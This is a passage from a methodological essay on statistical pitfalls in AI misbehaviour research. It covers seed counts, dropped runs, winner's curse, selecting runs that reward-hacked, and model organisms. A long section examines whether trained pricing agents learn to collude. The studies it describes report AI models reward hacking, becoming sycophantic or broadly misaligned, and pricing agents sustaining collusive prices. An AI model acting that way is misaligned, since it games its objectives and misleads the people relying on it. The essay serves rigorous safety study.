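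Those numbers apply to ranking algorithms that often perform similarly, and a study of misbehaviour may be looking for a much larger effect. Jordan and colleagues also suggest devoting fewer resources to rankings and more to controlled experiments that test why an algorithm behaves as it does, an approach that suits misbehaviour research well.

### What studies of misbehaviour use

Recent studies of language models mostly use one to ten runs per condition. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for instance, repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the average. The last column below applies the bound for clean runs to each design.

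| Study | Runs per condition | Highest rate compatible with no misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues (o3 checkpoints) | 1 | 95% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 | 78% |
| *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* | 3 | 63% |
| Jose and Stastny | 4 or 5 | 53% or 45% |
| Deng and colleagues (main test recipes) | 10 | 26% |

The last column matters for the conditions in which these studies found no misbehaviour. It isn't a criticism of their main results, because the studies did find misbehaviour in other conditions.

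With two seeds per model, as Schreiber and Goldstein used, a model's classification can easily depend on luck. Suppose half of a model's runs would show a significant effect. Both seeds would then show it 25% of the time, only one 50% of the time, and neither 25% of the time. Some of the seven models with no significant effect on either seed could therefore be susceptible.

A count of significant results reflects how noisy each model's answers were as well as the size of the effects. A gap of 1.34 points on the alignment scale was not significant for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, while a smaller gap of 1.00 was significant for Qwen3-30B-Base.

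### When a few seeds are enough

Some quantities hardly depend on the seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five language models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of only 0.008. By the power formula, three or four runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced almost as much spread as varying both.

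Even when the loss is steady, a model's behaviour can be stable across runs in some respects and erratic in others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a model trained to reason in Greek did so with all three seeds, and its average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But its accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across those seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition.

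Verma defends using a single seed for measurements whose variation can be bounded from one trial. The example is a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft words, which a larger one accepts or rejects. The number of accepted words varied little between prompts and hardly changed with the sampling settings, so one seed gave an estimate accurate to about two percentage points. This reasoning applies to measurements of a finished model but not to the effects of training, because consistent results on a thousand prompts still come from one training run. Verma excludes training gains and claims of stability for that reason. An earlier claim in the same project, that 4-bit training did not reduce quality, was based on one seed and had to be retracted.

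Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment does not depend heavily on the details of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice while varying the learning-rate schedule. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other, which would suggest that training could produce a safer model without fitting the data less well. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they added evaluation questions. Selecting the largest of many noisy differences exaggerates its size, so at least part of the apparent advantage was measurement error.

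If misalignment mostly depends on how well a model has learned the bad data, a few runs may represent the rest fairly well. But Zhang and colleagues varied learning schedules rather than seeds, and used only one model and one dataset. The twofold difference between two seeds of Llama-3.1-70B, described in the first section, suggests that a few runs may not be representative.

Large effects also take fewer runs to detect. The nine runs that Jose and Stastny compared were enough because the two groups' scores didn't overlap. A researcher can't know in advance whether an effect will be that large, but repeating one condition with new seeds before comparing conditions gives a first estimate of the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used one additional training run for this check.

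## Which runs and checkpoints are kept

The intervals for different numbers of seeds assume that the researcher counts every run. Published results often cover fewer runs, because some crash, researchers drop settings that look unpromising, and a paper has room for only a few transcripts. Leaving runs out does no harm if the reason is unrelated to misbehaviour, but often the two are related.

| Filter | Effect on the reported misbehaviour rate | When it is legitimate |
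|---|---|---|
| Dropping crashed or unconverged runs | Up if the dropped runs were cleaner than the rest, down if they were worse | The failure is unrelated to behaviour, or the report gives bounds |
| Keeping the best setting of a sweep | Up if "best" means the most misbehaviour, or a reward that cheating helps to earn; down if it means the safest | The claim covers only that setting, and the rate comes from new seeds |
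| Choosing a checkpoint after seeing its scores | Towards whatever the researcher was looking for | The claim is only that the behaviour can occur, or new runs test the same selection rule |
| Analysing only runs that learned the hack | To 100% for hacking itself; either way for other misbehaviour | The question is about models that hack, and the report says how many runs didn't |
| Printing chosen transcripts | None, but readers may guess a rate that is too high | The transcripts illustrate a count |

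### One example in twenty runs

Suppose a training method leads to misbehaviour in 10% of runs. The chance that 20 runs include at least one case is:

**1 − 0.9^20 = 88%**

A researcher who wants an example of misbehaviour will therefore probably get one. One example is enough to show that the misbehaviour can occur, and the other runs don't weaken that claim. But the example needs checking, because if the test for misbehaviour wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, 20 clean runs will produce at least one false case 18% of the time.

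The same example is very poor evidence of frequency, because almost any rate would have produced it.

| True run-level rate | Chance of at least one case in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

A reader who knows only that 20 runs produced at least one case can rule out rates below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, but can't rule out any high rate. An actual count is much more useful, since 2 cases in 20 runs give an exact interval of 1% to 32%. If the researcher doesn't report the number of runs, the reader can't set even a lower limit.

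Examples of misbehaviour are even easier to select from individual rollouts. If an agent cheats in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, 10,000 rollouts will contain about ten cases, enough to fill an appendix with alarming transcripts.

### Runs that never finished

In the first section's invented example, 8 of 20 runs misbehaved and four had not converged, which left a possible range of 40% to 60%. In general, if m runs misbehaved, u have unknown outcomes and n is the total:

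**lowest possible rate = m / n**

**highest possible rate = (m + u) / n**

The distance between the bounds is always the share of missing runs.

Counting only converged runs gave 50%, which amounts to assuming that the four missing runs would misbehave as often as the other sixteen. That looks doubtful because all four used setting B, and only one of the six converged B runs misbehaved. If the missing runs misbehaved at that rate, the overall figure would be about 43%.

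Bounds can also help to compare settings. Setting A has no missing runs and a rate of 70%, and B's rate must be between 10% and 50%, so A's is higher whatever happened in the missing runs. But the bounds don't include sampling error. The difference between 7 of 10 and 1 of 10 is significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02), but the difference between 7 of 10 and 5 of 10 is not (p = 0.65). For the overall rate, the exact intervals for 8 of 20 and 12 of 20 together cover 19% to 81%.

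An unfinished run with no hacking doesn't show that the agent would not hack with more training, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of a method meant to reduce reward hacking, reports such runs. Its pilot runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the agents that learned from a trained approval model showed no hacking. With longer training, these agents might have become competent or started to hack.

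A run may crash, for example, because the model's answers grew too long for the computer's memory. Dropping such a run is risky, since long answers may go along with the behaviour under study. Patterson and colleagues compare dropping runs with research on rats in mazes, where scientists commonly exclude animals that still perform poorly after several retries because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify removing bad runs.

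Choosing runs by a rule that ignores their results avoids the problem. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, one condition ended up with more seeds than planned. The plotting code uses at most ten seeds from each condition, regardless of their results, so the extra runs can't bias the comparison.

Bounds are just as easy to calculate for published work. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models to misbehave, then tested whether consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, reduced or increased the misbehaviour. They excluded models in which the first step had failed. Their grid of models, seeds and methods implies 175 runs for each kind of misbehaviour. The results cover all 175 runs for reward hacking but only 160 for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment fell in 72%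 of those 160. Across all 175, the share would be 66% if it fell in none of the missing 15 and 74% if it fell in all of them, so the exclusions can't have produced the majority.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a researcher tries ten settings and measures an average misbehaviour score from 0 to 100 for each. The true score is 20 in every setting, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten measured scores will be 27.7.

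The expected error of the highest score is the standard error times a factor that depends only on the number of settings:

| Settings tried | Factor | Average highest score | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 25.8 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 27.7 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 32.5 | 7.5 |

The last column covers the case where a developer tries many safety measures and reports the one that worked best. If the developer tries ten measures and none has any effect, the best will still seem to have cut misbehaviour by more than a third.

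Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it also invalidates the usual confidence interval, which assumes that nobody chose the score for being high.

The bias is smaller when the settings' true scores differ. If those scores also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten measured scores will be about 10.9 points above the average, and half of that gap will be luck.

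Running the winner again with new seeds removes the bias. A measured score is the true score plus some luck, and picking the highest score tends to select settings that had good luck. The new runs didn't affect the choice, so their luck averages out to zero. This works only if the researcher leaves the old runs out of the new average, because pooling equal numbers of old and new runs would keep half the bias, or 3.8 of the original 7.7 points.

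Li and colleagues evaluated nine of the reinforcement-learning programs selected by their search a second time, and reported the second scores. These were lower than the first for seven programs, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible result, and higher for two. But according to their protocol, nearly every result used the same three seeds (0, 42 and 123), so some of the chance effects that raised the first scores may also have raised the second.

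New seeds give a fair score for the chosen setting, but they don't show that it was the right one to choose. Patterson and colleagues warn that the two-step method tends to underestimate the true maximum, because noise in the first step may have made a worse setting look best. This matters for safety claims such as "misbehaviour stayed below 30% in every setting". If the setting that looked worst was really the second-worst, a hundred new runs of it could measure its rate very precisely and still underestimate the highest rate.

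If new runs cost too much, a researcher can correct the original scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026) groups the methods into five families: sample splitting, resampling, conditional inference, empirical Bayes and empirical likelihood. Sample splitting is the simplest. The researcher picks the winner with half of the seeds and estimates its score with the other half, which removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In the example above, the standard error would rise from 5 points to about 7. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates recovers some of the lost precision.

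Choosing the worst-looking checkpoint of a run causes the same bias, though usually a smaller one, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to resemble each other. Zrnic and Fithian's correction allows for candidates that depend on each other. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the bias due to chance in the original test, but not the bias due to chance in the training run. To find out how often training produces such a checkpoint, a researcher would have to train new runs and apply the same selection rule to each. Jose and Stastny avoided choosing among checkpoints by measuring every run at its final one.

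### Comparing only the runs that hacked

Some questions concern only runs that learned to hack. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether their invented documents would keep a model that learns to hack from becoming broadly misaligned. Including runs that never hacked in the same average would obscure the answer, so they averaged misalignment separately for hacking and non-hacking runs.

But the documents may also change which runs hack. In an invented example, chance early in training makes ten of 20 runs bold and ten cautious. Only the bold runs hack without the documents, while all 20 hack with them. Without the documents, the bold runs end with a misalignment score of 60 and the cautious runs with 20.

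| | Bold runs | Cautious runs | Average, all runs | Average, runs that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 60, hack | 20, don't hack | 40 | 60 |
| Documents that don't affect misalignment | 60, hack | 20, hack | 40 | 40 |
| Documents that add 20 points to every run | 80, hack | 40, hack | 60 | 60 |

If the documents have no effect on misalignment, the comparison among hacking runs still shows a drop from 60 to 40, because that group now includes the cautious runs. If the documents raise misalignment by 20 points in every run, the comparison shows no difference. The averages over all runs are correct in both cases.

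This is an old problem in statistics. *Causal Inference* (2017) credits Cochran, in 1957, and Rosenbaum, in 1984, with showing that adjusting for something the treatment may have changed generally biases the estimated effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses vaccines as an example. People who catch a disease despite a vaccine probably differ from those who would have caught it without one, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people only among the infected can mislead.

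Assigning a treatment at random doesn't ensure that the groups left at the end of a trial are comparable. Piccininni and Stensrud (2026), in *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms*, imagine a randomised trial of plastic surgery that measures quality of life after six months. More patients die before then in the surgery group, so the survivors of the two groups may differ in health even though the original groups did not.

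One solution is to measure the effect only on patients who would have survived under either treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this the survivor average causal effect. For training runs, it would be the effect of the documents on runs that would hack with or without them. Unlike a doctor, who can't give the same patient both treatments, a researcher can train the same seed with and without the documents. This is still only an approximation, because two different models may find the hack at different times despite sharing a seed.

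Piccininni and Stensrud also find that the simple comparison works if the treatment multiplies every unit's chance of staying in the analysis by the same factor. Suppose 80% of bold runs and 40% of cautious runs hack, and a treatment halves both rates, to 40% and 20%. Bold runs then make up two-thirds of the hacking runs with or without the treatment, so the comparison is fair. A treatment that makes nearly every run hack doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the rate for bold runs by a quarter and more than doubles it for cautious ones.

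Jose and Stastny's documents seem to have worked more like that. Nearly every run of the document-trained model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, and this model learned to hack more reliably than the original. The direction of any bias is unclear. The comparison understated the documents' harm if the original model's hacking runs were the ones most prone to misalignment, and overstated it if they were the least prone. The size of any bias depends on how many of the original model's runs failed to hack.

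Runs that began hacking earlier might also have received more training on hacking, which would make the comparison unfair in another way. Jose and Stastny argue that they didn't, because training barely changes a model once all its attempts at a problem earn the same reward. Consistent with this, misalignment in the document-trained runs stayed flat after hacking reached its maximum.

Africa and Mani's exclusions don't have this problem. They removed models before consistency training began, so the training couldn't influence which models stayed. Their comparison covers a narrower group of models but is fair within that group.

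### Models selected to misbehave

Researchers who build a misbehaving model on purpose have a good reason to select for misbehaviour. Biologists who study a disease breed mice that get it, and they don't treat the disease rate in a laboratory strain as an estimate of the rate in wild mice. Africa and Mani borrow the biologists' term *model organism* for a model trained to show a particular failure. They needed such models to see how consistency training affects misalignment.

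*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* similarly defends its artificial training data as a way to show that an effect is possible and to isolate it. The researchers then looked for the effect in ordinary data from Dolly, a public dataset for training assistants. They picked 391 examples in which the answer chooses between options, such as vehicles that might get a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset. Because the 391 examples were selected, the experiment shows that suitable examples exist in ordinary data but not how often ordinary training would cause the problem.

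Patterson and colleagues consider both demonstrations and scientific studies useful, and object only to confusing them. To prevent that confusion, researchers who report on a selected model have to say how many attempts it took to get it. Africa and Mani planned to include a fifth kind of misbehaviour, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training data that seems unrelated to it. They dropped it after fewer than 20% of 25 runs produced a measurable preference, and they said so in an appendix. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily conclude that they had no trouble inducing any of the failures they tried.

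The report also has to describe how the researchers made the model, because this can reverse the result. In Africa and Mani's experiments, one form of consistency training reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by 19 percentage points on average. Irpan and colleagues had earlier found that such training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models were mostly not sycophantic before training. The method trains a model to repeat its own answers, so a model that is already sycophantic becomes more consistently so. They also caution that models with artificially induced failures may be poor stand-ins for models that develop them naturally.

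### Choosing what counts as misbehaviour

Researchers also filter the measurements within each run. Jose and Stastny used an automated auditor with 173 test scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. They kept 101 scenarios and 8 dimensions, choosing the dimensions partly because they showed differences between models. This makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the average difference larger than it would be if they had included dimensions on which all models score alike. The result doesn't depend on one favourable measure, though, since the document-trained hacking models scored worse than the original ones on all ten parts of the combined score.

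Africa and Mani discard incoherent answers when they measure emergent misalignment. If 30 of 100 answers are incoherent and 14 of the other 70 are misaligned, the reported rate is 20% instead of 14%. This filter is reasonable when the question is about bad advice that sounds deliberate, not gibberish. But training can make a model less coherent, and the filter then removes a different share of answers after training than before. The same problem arises when only the runs that hacked are compared. Reporting the share discarded before and after training would show whether this had happened.

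A cut-off for misalignment is easier to check because the researcher can move it. In the context-confusion study, researchers trained four models on advice that is fine in one setting, such as selecting farm animals by sex, then asked them about another, such as hiring people. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and answers scoring 70 or more counted as misaligned. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

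The researchers repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the overall pattern before and after training held across all four models and all three subjects. The claim that this training increases misalignment therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 70 as the cut-off, although the figure of 51.1% does. The evidence is strongest for gender equality, where the increase was very large. On questions about physical safety, the two Llama models gave misaligned answers 21% and 26% of the time before training, and their rates rose by only about six percentage points.

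## Whether trained pricing agents collude

Researchers can count misaligned answers by setting a cut-off on a scale. Collusion between pricing agents is harder to count because economists don't define it by how high the price is. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who says collusion requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. Without such a scheme, prices may be high only because neither agent has learned how much it could earn by undercutting the other.

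Some trained agents keep prices high without punishing rivals that undercut them. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick reports that one common learning method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could have undercut those agents in every period without any response. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop software that fails so badly to optimise, so whether agents punish undercutting also affects how long high prices would last.

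### The forced price cut

After training, Calvano and colleagues tested whether the agents punished price cuts. They forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's last price. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first agent returned to its own in the next period.

When one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival on average responded with a cut of its own, and both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. The forced cut typically reduced the discounted profits of the agent that made it by 3–4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

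Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced price cut, both agents cut further before their prices recovered. This is consistent with punishment, and they use it to answer the objection that prices were just settling back to their earlier level, in which case they wouldn't have fallen further first. They also found that the rival's response was harsher in settings where profits were higher (a correlation of 0.76).

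### Strategies that pass the test without colluding

Den Boer and colleagues object that much of this evidence consists of averages, which could hide runs with a completely different pattern. They want a formal definition of the pattern, a count of the runs that fit it, and tests of permanent price cuts and price rises.

Their main objection would apply even if every run fitted. They constructed a pair of strategies for the two-price game that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium:

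| Last period | Firm A's next price | Firm B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the high price | High | High |
| Only A cut | Low | Low |
| Only B cut | High | High |
| Both charged the low price | High | High |

Suppose a researcher forces firm A to cut its price. A earns 0.3679 in that period instead of 0.3375. In the next period both firms charge the low price and earn 0.2229 each, and then both return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.109 from the rival's response, so the cut is unprofitable.

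But A never responds to a cut by B. B could charge the low price forever and earn 9% more in every period, so these strategies give B no reason to keep its price high. In this small example, testing a forced cut by B as well as one by A would reveal the problem. With 15 prices, an agent could deviate in far too many ways to test each one.

### What happened in 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same 15-price market, each pair with its own seed. Training lasted a fixed two million periods. They then switched off learning and exploration and tested the frozen strategies.

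Their collusion index resembles the profit gain Δ but uses prices instead of profits, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.668, and if both firms charged the price corresponding to that average, Δ would be about 86%, almost the same as the 85% in the original experiment.

The original pattern also reappeared. After one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. Nearly every pair showed the pattern, so averaging did not create it.

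Next, they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, from the usual 1.78 to an average of about 1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price rises in the same market.

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the original researchers, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, call it puzzling that an agent would punish a competitor for charging more. They say this is still consistent with genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that point, but their result weakens the argument from small cuts. The rival's price also moved well away from its usual level after a forced rise before coming back, so this movement isn't specific to undercutting.

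### Prices with nowhere else to go

Two frozen agents with a one-period memory behave completely predictably: the last pair of prices determines the next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually repeat, and from then on they follow the same cycle forever. (A constant price counts as a cycle of length one.)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced every pair of agents from all 225 starting states. For 914 pairs (89%), every starting state led to the same price cycle. These agents' prices would have returned to the cycle from any state, so we can't infer anything about a forced cut from the fact that prices returned after it.

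They also asked how often prices would return without any training. They filled the agents' tables with random estimates from the same range of values, made 1,024 random pairs, and repeated the test.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices returned exactly to their earlier level or cycle | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until they returned | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate cycles per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
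| Average share of states leading to the main cycle | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns that ended with an index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Training raised prices and made the return to earlier prices faster and more reliable. But a return is only 1.4 times as common in trained pairs as in random ones, so it's weak evidence that the agents learned to restore cooperation. The rival's price cut and the lost profit would also need to be compared with random pairs before they could count as evidence of learning.

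In the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues reported that prices returned from every possible state in 92% of their runs. They took this as a sign that the agents restart cooperation even after both have deviated. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) interprets similar maps in the same way, but also examines the states the agents pass through on the way back. In three of its four example runs, deviations led to a state with very low prices before the agents returned to high ones.

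Strategies that lead to a single destination from every state can also be collusive. Win-stay, lose-shift, the collusive equilibrium that many pairs reached in the two-price game, leads back to high prices from all four states. So do the strategies in the table for firms A and B, but they are not an equilibrium. The map of prices shows the same return to high prices in both cases, so only a calculation of what each firm could gain by deviating can distinguish them.

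Some of the other tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are less informative. They paired each trained agent with a scripted grim-trigger opponent that started with a cooperative price. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut it within four periods, which permanently ended the high prices. But the agents were no longer learning and had never met this opponent. Many had probably settled on a different price with their own partners, so the opening price may have put them in an unfamiliar state where they charge low prices anyway.

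They also compared each agent's responses with the price that would earn the most in a single period, and found an average correlation of only 0.18. A colluding agent wouldn't closely match that price.

A more useful test showed that the agents' tables were large enough to hold a punishment scheme. The researchers wrote two such schemes by hand in a table of the same size. One punished a five-period price cut for exactly five periods, and the other punished it permanently.

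### A deviation that pays

In the forced-cut test, the agent cuts its price for one period and then goes back to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that this was unprofitable in most pairs (946, or 92%), with an average gain of 0.035 in the period of the cut and an average discounted loss of 0.208 afterwards.

However, an agent exploiting its rival wouldn't have to return to its old strategy after cutting its price. In an invented example, a seller normally earns 10 per period and can earn 12 once by cutting its price. If it then returns to its old strategy, it earns only 6 in each of the next two periods while prices recover, so it earns 6 less overall than if it had not cut. But if it responds to the rival's lower price by going slightly lower still, it might earn 11 in every later period, which would make the same initial cut profitable.

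Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for every agent. Once the partner's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a one-player problem with 225 states, which dynamic programming can solve exactly. The method looks for a value V for each state s that satisfies:

**V(s) = highest value over all prices of [profit now + 0.95 × V(next state)]**

The calculation accounts for the partner's reaction to every price. The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% in one case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

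So the rival's response makes a one-period price cut unprofitable, but an agent could usually earn more with a different plan. The agents don't find that plan because they have stopped exploring, so nothing corrects their estimates. The same thing happens when a high price locks in.

This result appears to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that the agents' strategies were best responses to each other in about half of the runs, at least in the states the agents reached, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one price change at a time and had the agent return to its old strategy afterwards.

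The description in the 2020 paper could support either interpretation. It refers to best responses, but also to solving a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the agent's later choices are fixed. If the older figure measures single changes, the results are compatible, because small improvements add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 0.9% of total discounted profit adds up to about 17.5% if repeated in every period. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 states, including those the agents normally don't reach.

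The fixed budget might also have contributed to the difference, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained another five pairs under the original stability rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan gained 10.4% on average. The original rule therefore doesn't reliably remove the gain. Gains vary too much between agents for five pairs to establish how large the gain usually is under that rule, or whether the rule caused the drop from 17.5%.

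The test is also demanding, as the researchers acknowledge, because no learning agent solves its rival's strategy exactly. A human cartel might not pass it. Still, the claim that punishment keeps prices high implies that deviating is unprofitable, and most of these agents could profit by deviating.

Tests of newer agents haven't resolved the question. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, most of the profitable one-period price cuts gained at most 1%, which suggests that there was little to exploit. But that test also returned the agent to its old strategy after one period. Frick then studied punishments only in the cases where the cut wasn't profitable, and warns that applying the results to all runs would overstate how reliably agents learn to collude. The average profit gain was about 30%, below the 40% that agents would get by choosing prices at random.

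### New partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took frozen agents from different runs and made 2,000 random new pairs. The collusion index fell by 80%, from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with the new ones, although an agent that has learned to punish undercutting might be expected to do so with a new rival as well. The index fell just as far when both agents had settled on the same price in their original pairs, so a shared price level wasn't enough to keep it high.

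Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier found the same with 20 prices in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). When frozen agents whose training had differed only in the seed were put into new pairs, they charged competitive prices on average. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because each agent had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. Agents that could see only their own last price learned simpler strategies, and for some cost levels they still charged high prices with a new partner.

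In the original experiment, where re-matched agents kept learning, the profit gain first fell to about 20%. If both firms charged the average price that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in their new pairs, the profit gain would be about 22%. So the two experiments agree closely on the initial profit gain when agents that did not train together are paired, but differ in what the researchers did next.

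Eschenbaum and colleagues also tried both versions. Frozen pairs never recovered, however long they played. When the agents kept learning, fairly high prices returned even without new exploration, but the researchers thought this recovery would take too long in a real market. Calvano and colleagues considered the recovery in their own experiment quite fast, but it still took tens of thousands of periods. If a period lasts five minutes, 30,000 periods take about 104 days, which might be acceptable to a firm that changes its software every few years.

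Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention between two agents, not a strategy that either one would bring to a new opponent. That seems right, but the original pairs may still have been colluding, because whether a strategy is part of an equilibrium always depends on the other player's strategy. In the two-price game, two win-stay, lose-shift agents return to high prices from all four states. If one of them plays against a grim-trigger agent instead, high prices last only if both agents start with them. From the other three states, the grim-trigger agent charges the low price forever.

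### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, agree that some high prices result from a failure to learn. In 2023 they called this *spurious* collusion, and reserved *genuine* collusion for high prices that agents maintain because they anticipate retaliation. To separate the two, they looked at markets in which retaliation can't work. An agent without memory can't punish a past price cut, and an agent that cares only about the current period has no reason to fear punishment. If prices stay high in these markets, the collusion must be spurious.

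They compared two ways of exploring in a market where the products are identical, each unit costs 1, and customers pay at most 2:

- With *optimistic initialisation*, the agent starts with estimates that are far too high. Whatever price it tries is a disappointment, so it moves on to another until its estimates match its profits.
- With random exploration, as in the original experiment, the agent starts with neutral estimates.

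Without memory, the optimistic agents settled on prices well above cost, while the randomly exploring agents almost always chose the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. With memory, the optimistic agents kept prices high even when they gave future profits almost no weight. The randomly exploring agents raised prices only when they gave future profits enough weight, and they then earned more than 80% of monopoly profits.

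This is probably the best evidence for genuine collusion, because prices rose only where punishment could work. Similarly, the profit gain in the original experiment fell from over 80% to 16% when the discount factor dropped from 0.95 to 0.35. But this is evidence that memory and patience matter, not that the learned punishments are strong enough. The 17.5% gain from the best plan was measured in agents that had both memory and patience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore call the deterrence incomplete, because it is genuine against a one-period cut but spurious against the best deviation.

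Researchers have also proposed explanations for high prices that don't require punishment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied simple agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Because the agents learn at the same time from the same outcomes, their estimates move together, which can keep them cooperating part of the time. This effect, which they call spontaneous coupling, disappears when agents explore carefully or also estimate what the prices they didn't choose would have earned.

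Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, applies a related idea to the original market. In this account, agents first judge each price while their rivals are also experimenting, and those judgements persist after the experiments end. Agents can then miss profitable price cuts, and the same learning process produces what looks like punishment. Lambin reports that agents without memory also reach supracompetitive prices in this market. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had found only a modest profit gain without memory, slightly more than the roughly 12% that comes from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid. Both descriptions could fit the same modest gain, so the dispute depends on how large it was.

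### Data, definitions and timing

Everyone in this dispute who simulated the original market found high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that the high prices are robust and that their own results don't remove the concern about consumers.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether half of trained pairs are in equilibrium or almost none | Data | Calculating the best plan for every agent in the original runs |
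| How high prices go without memory | Data | Running the same code and comparing profit gains |
| How high prices go with a finer price grid | Data | Using one stopping rule in both experiments |
| Whether a return from every state shows punishment | Definition | Stating in advance what would count as a punishment scheme |
| Whether collusion survives a change of partner | Stage of measurement | Reporting results before and after further learning |

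The disagreement over price grids shows how a stopping rule can change the size of a measured effect. With 100 possible prices, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an index of 0.24, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 37% if both firms charge the same price. An agent with 100 prices has a million cells to fill. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's budget of two million periods allowed an average of two updates per cell, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until the strategies were stable. This difference may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures come from agents that were not equally trained.

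Even a perfect test for punishment might not settle what counts as collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise. In their model, one firm commits to a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second firm draws its prices from a fixed distribution regardless of what its rival does, so it can't make threats. They prove that, for some no-regret algorithms, this pair of strategies can be an equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level. Customers would pay cartel-like prices, but the forced-cut test would detect no punishment by the second firm.

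When researchers measure prices also matters. In the June 2026 version of their critique, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning agents can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the profits the firms are trying to maximise. They add that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings and price lists, which suggests an explicit agreement. This argument is about whether firms would reach collusive equilibria on their own, which tests on fully trained agents cannot show.

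## A disputed replication about cheating on coding tests

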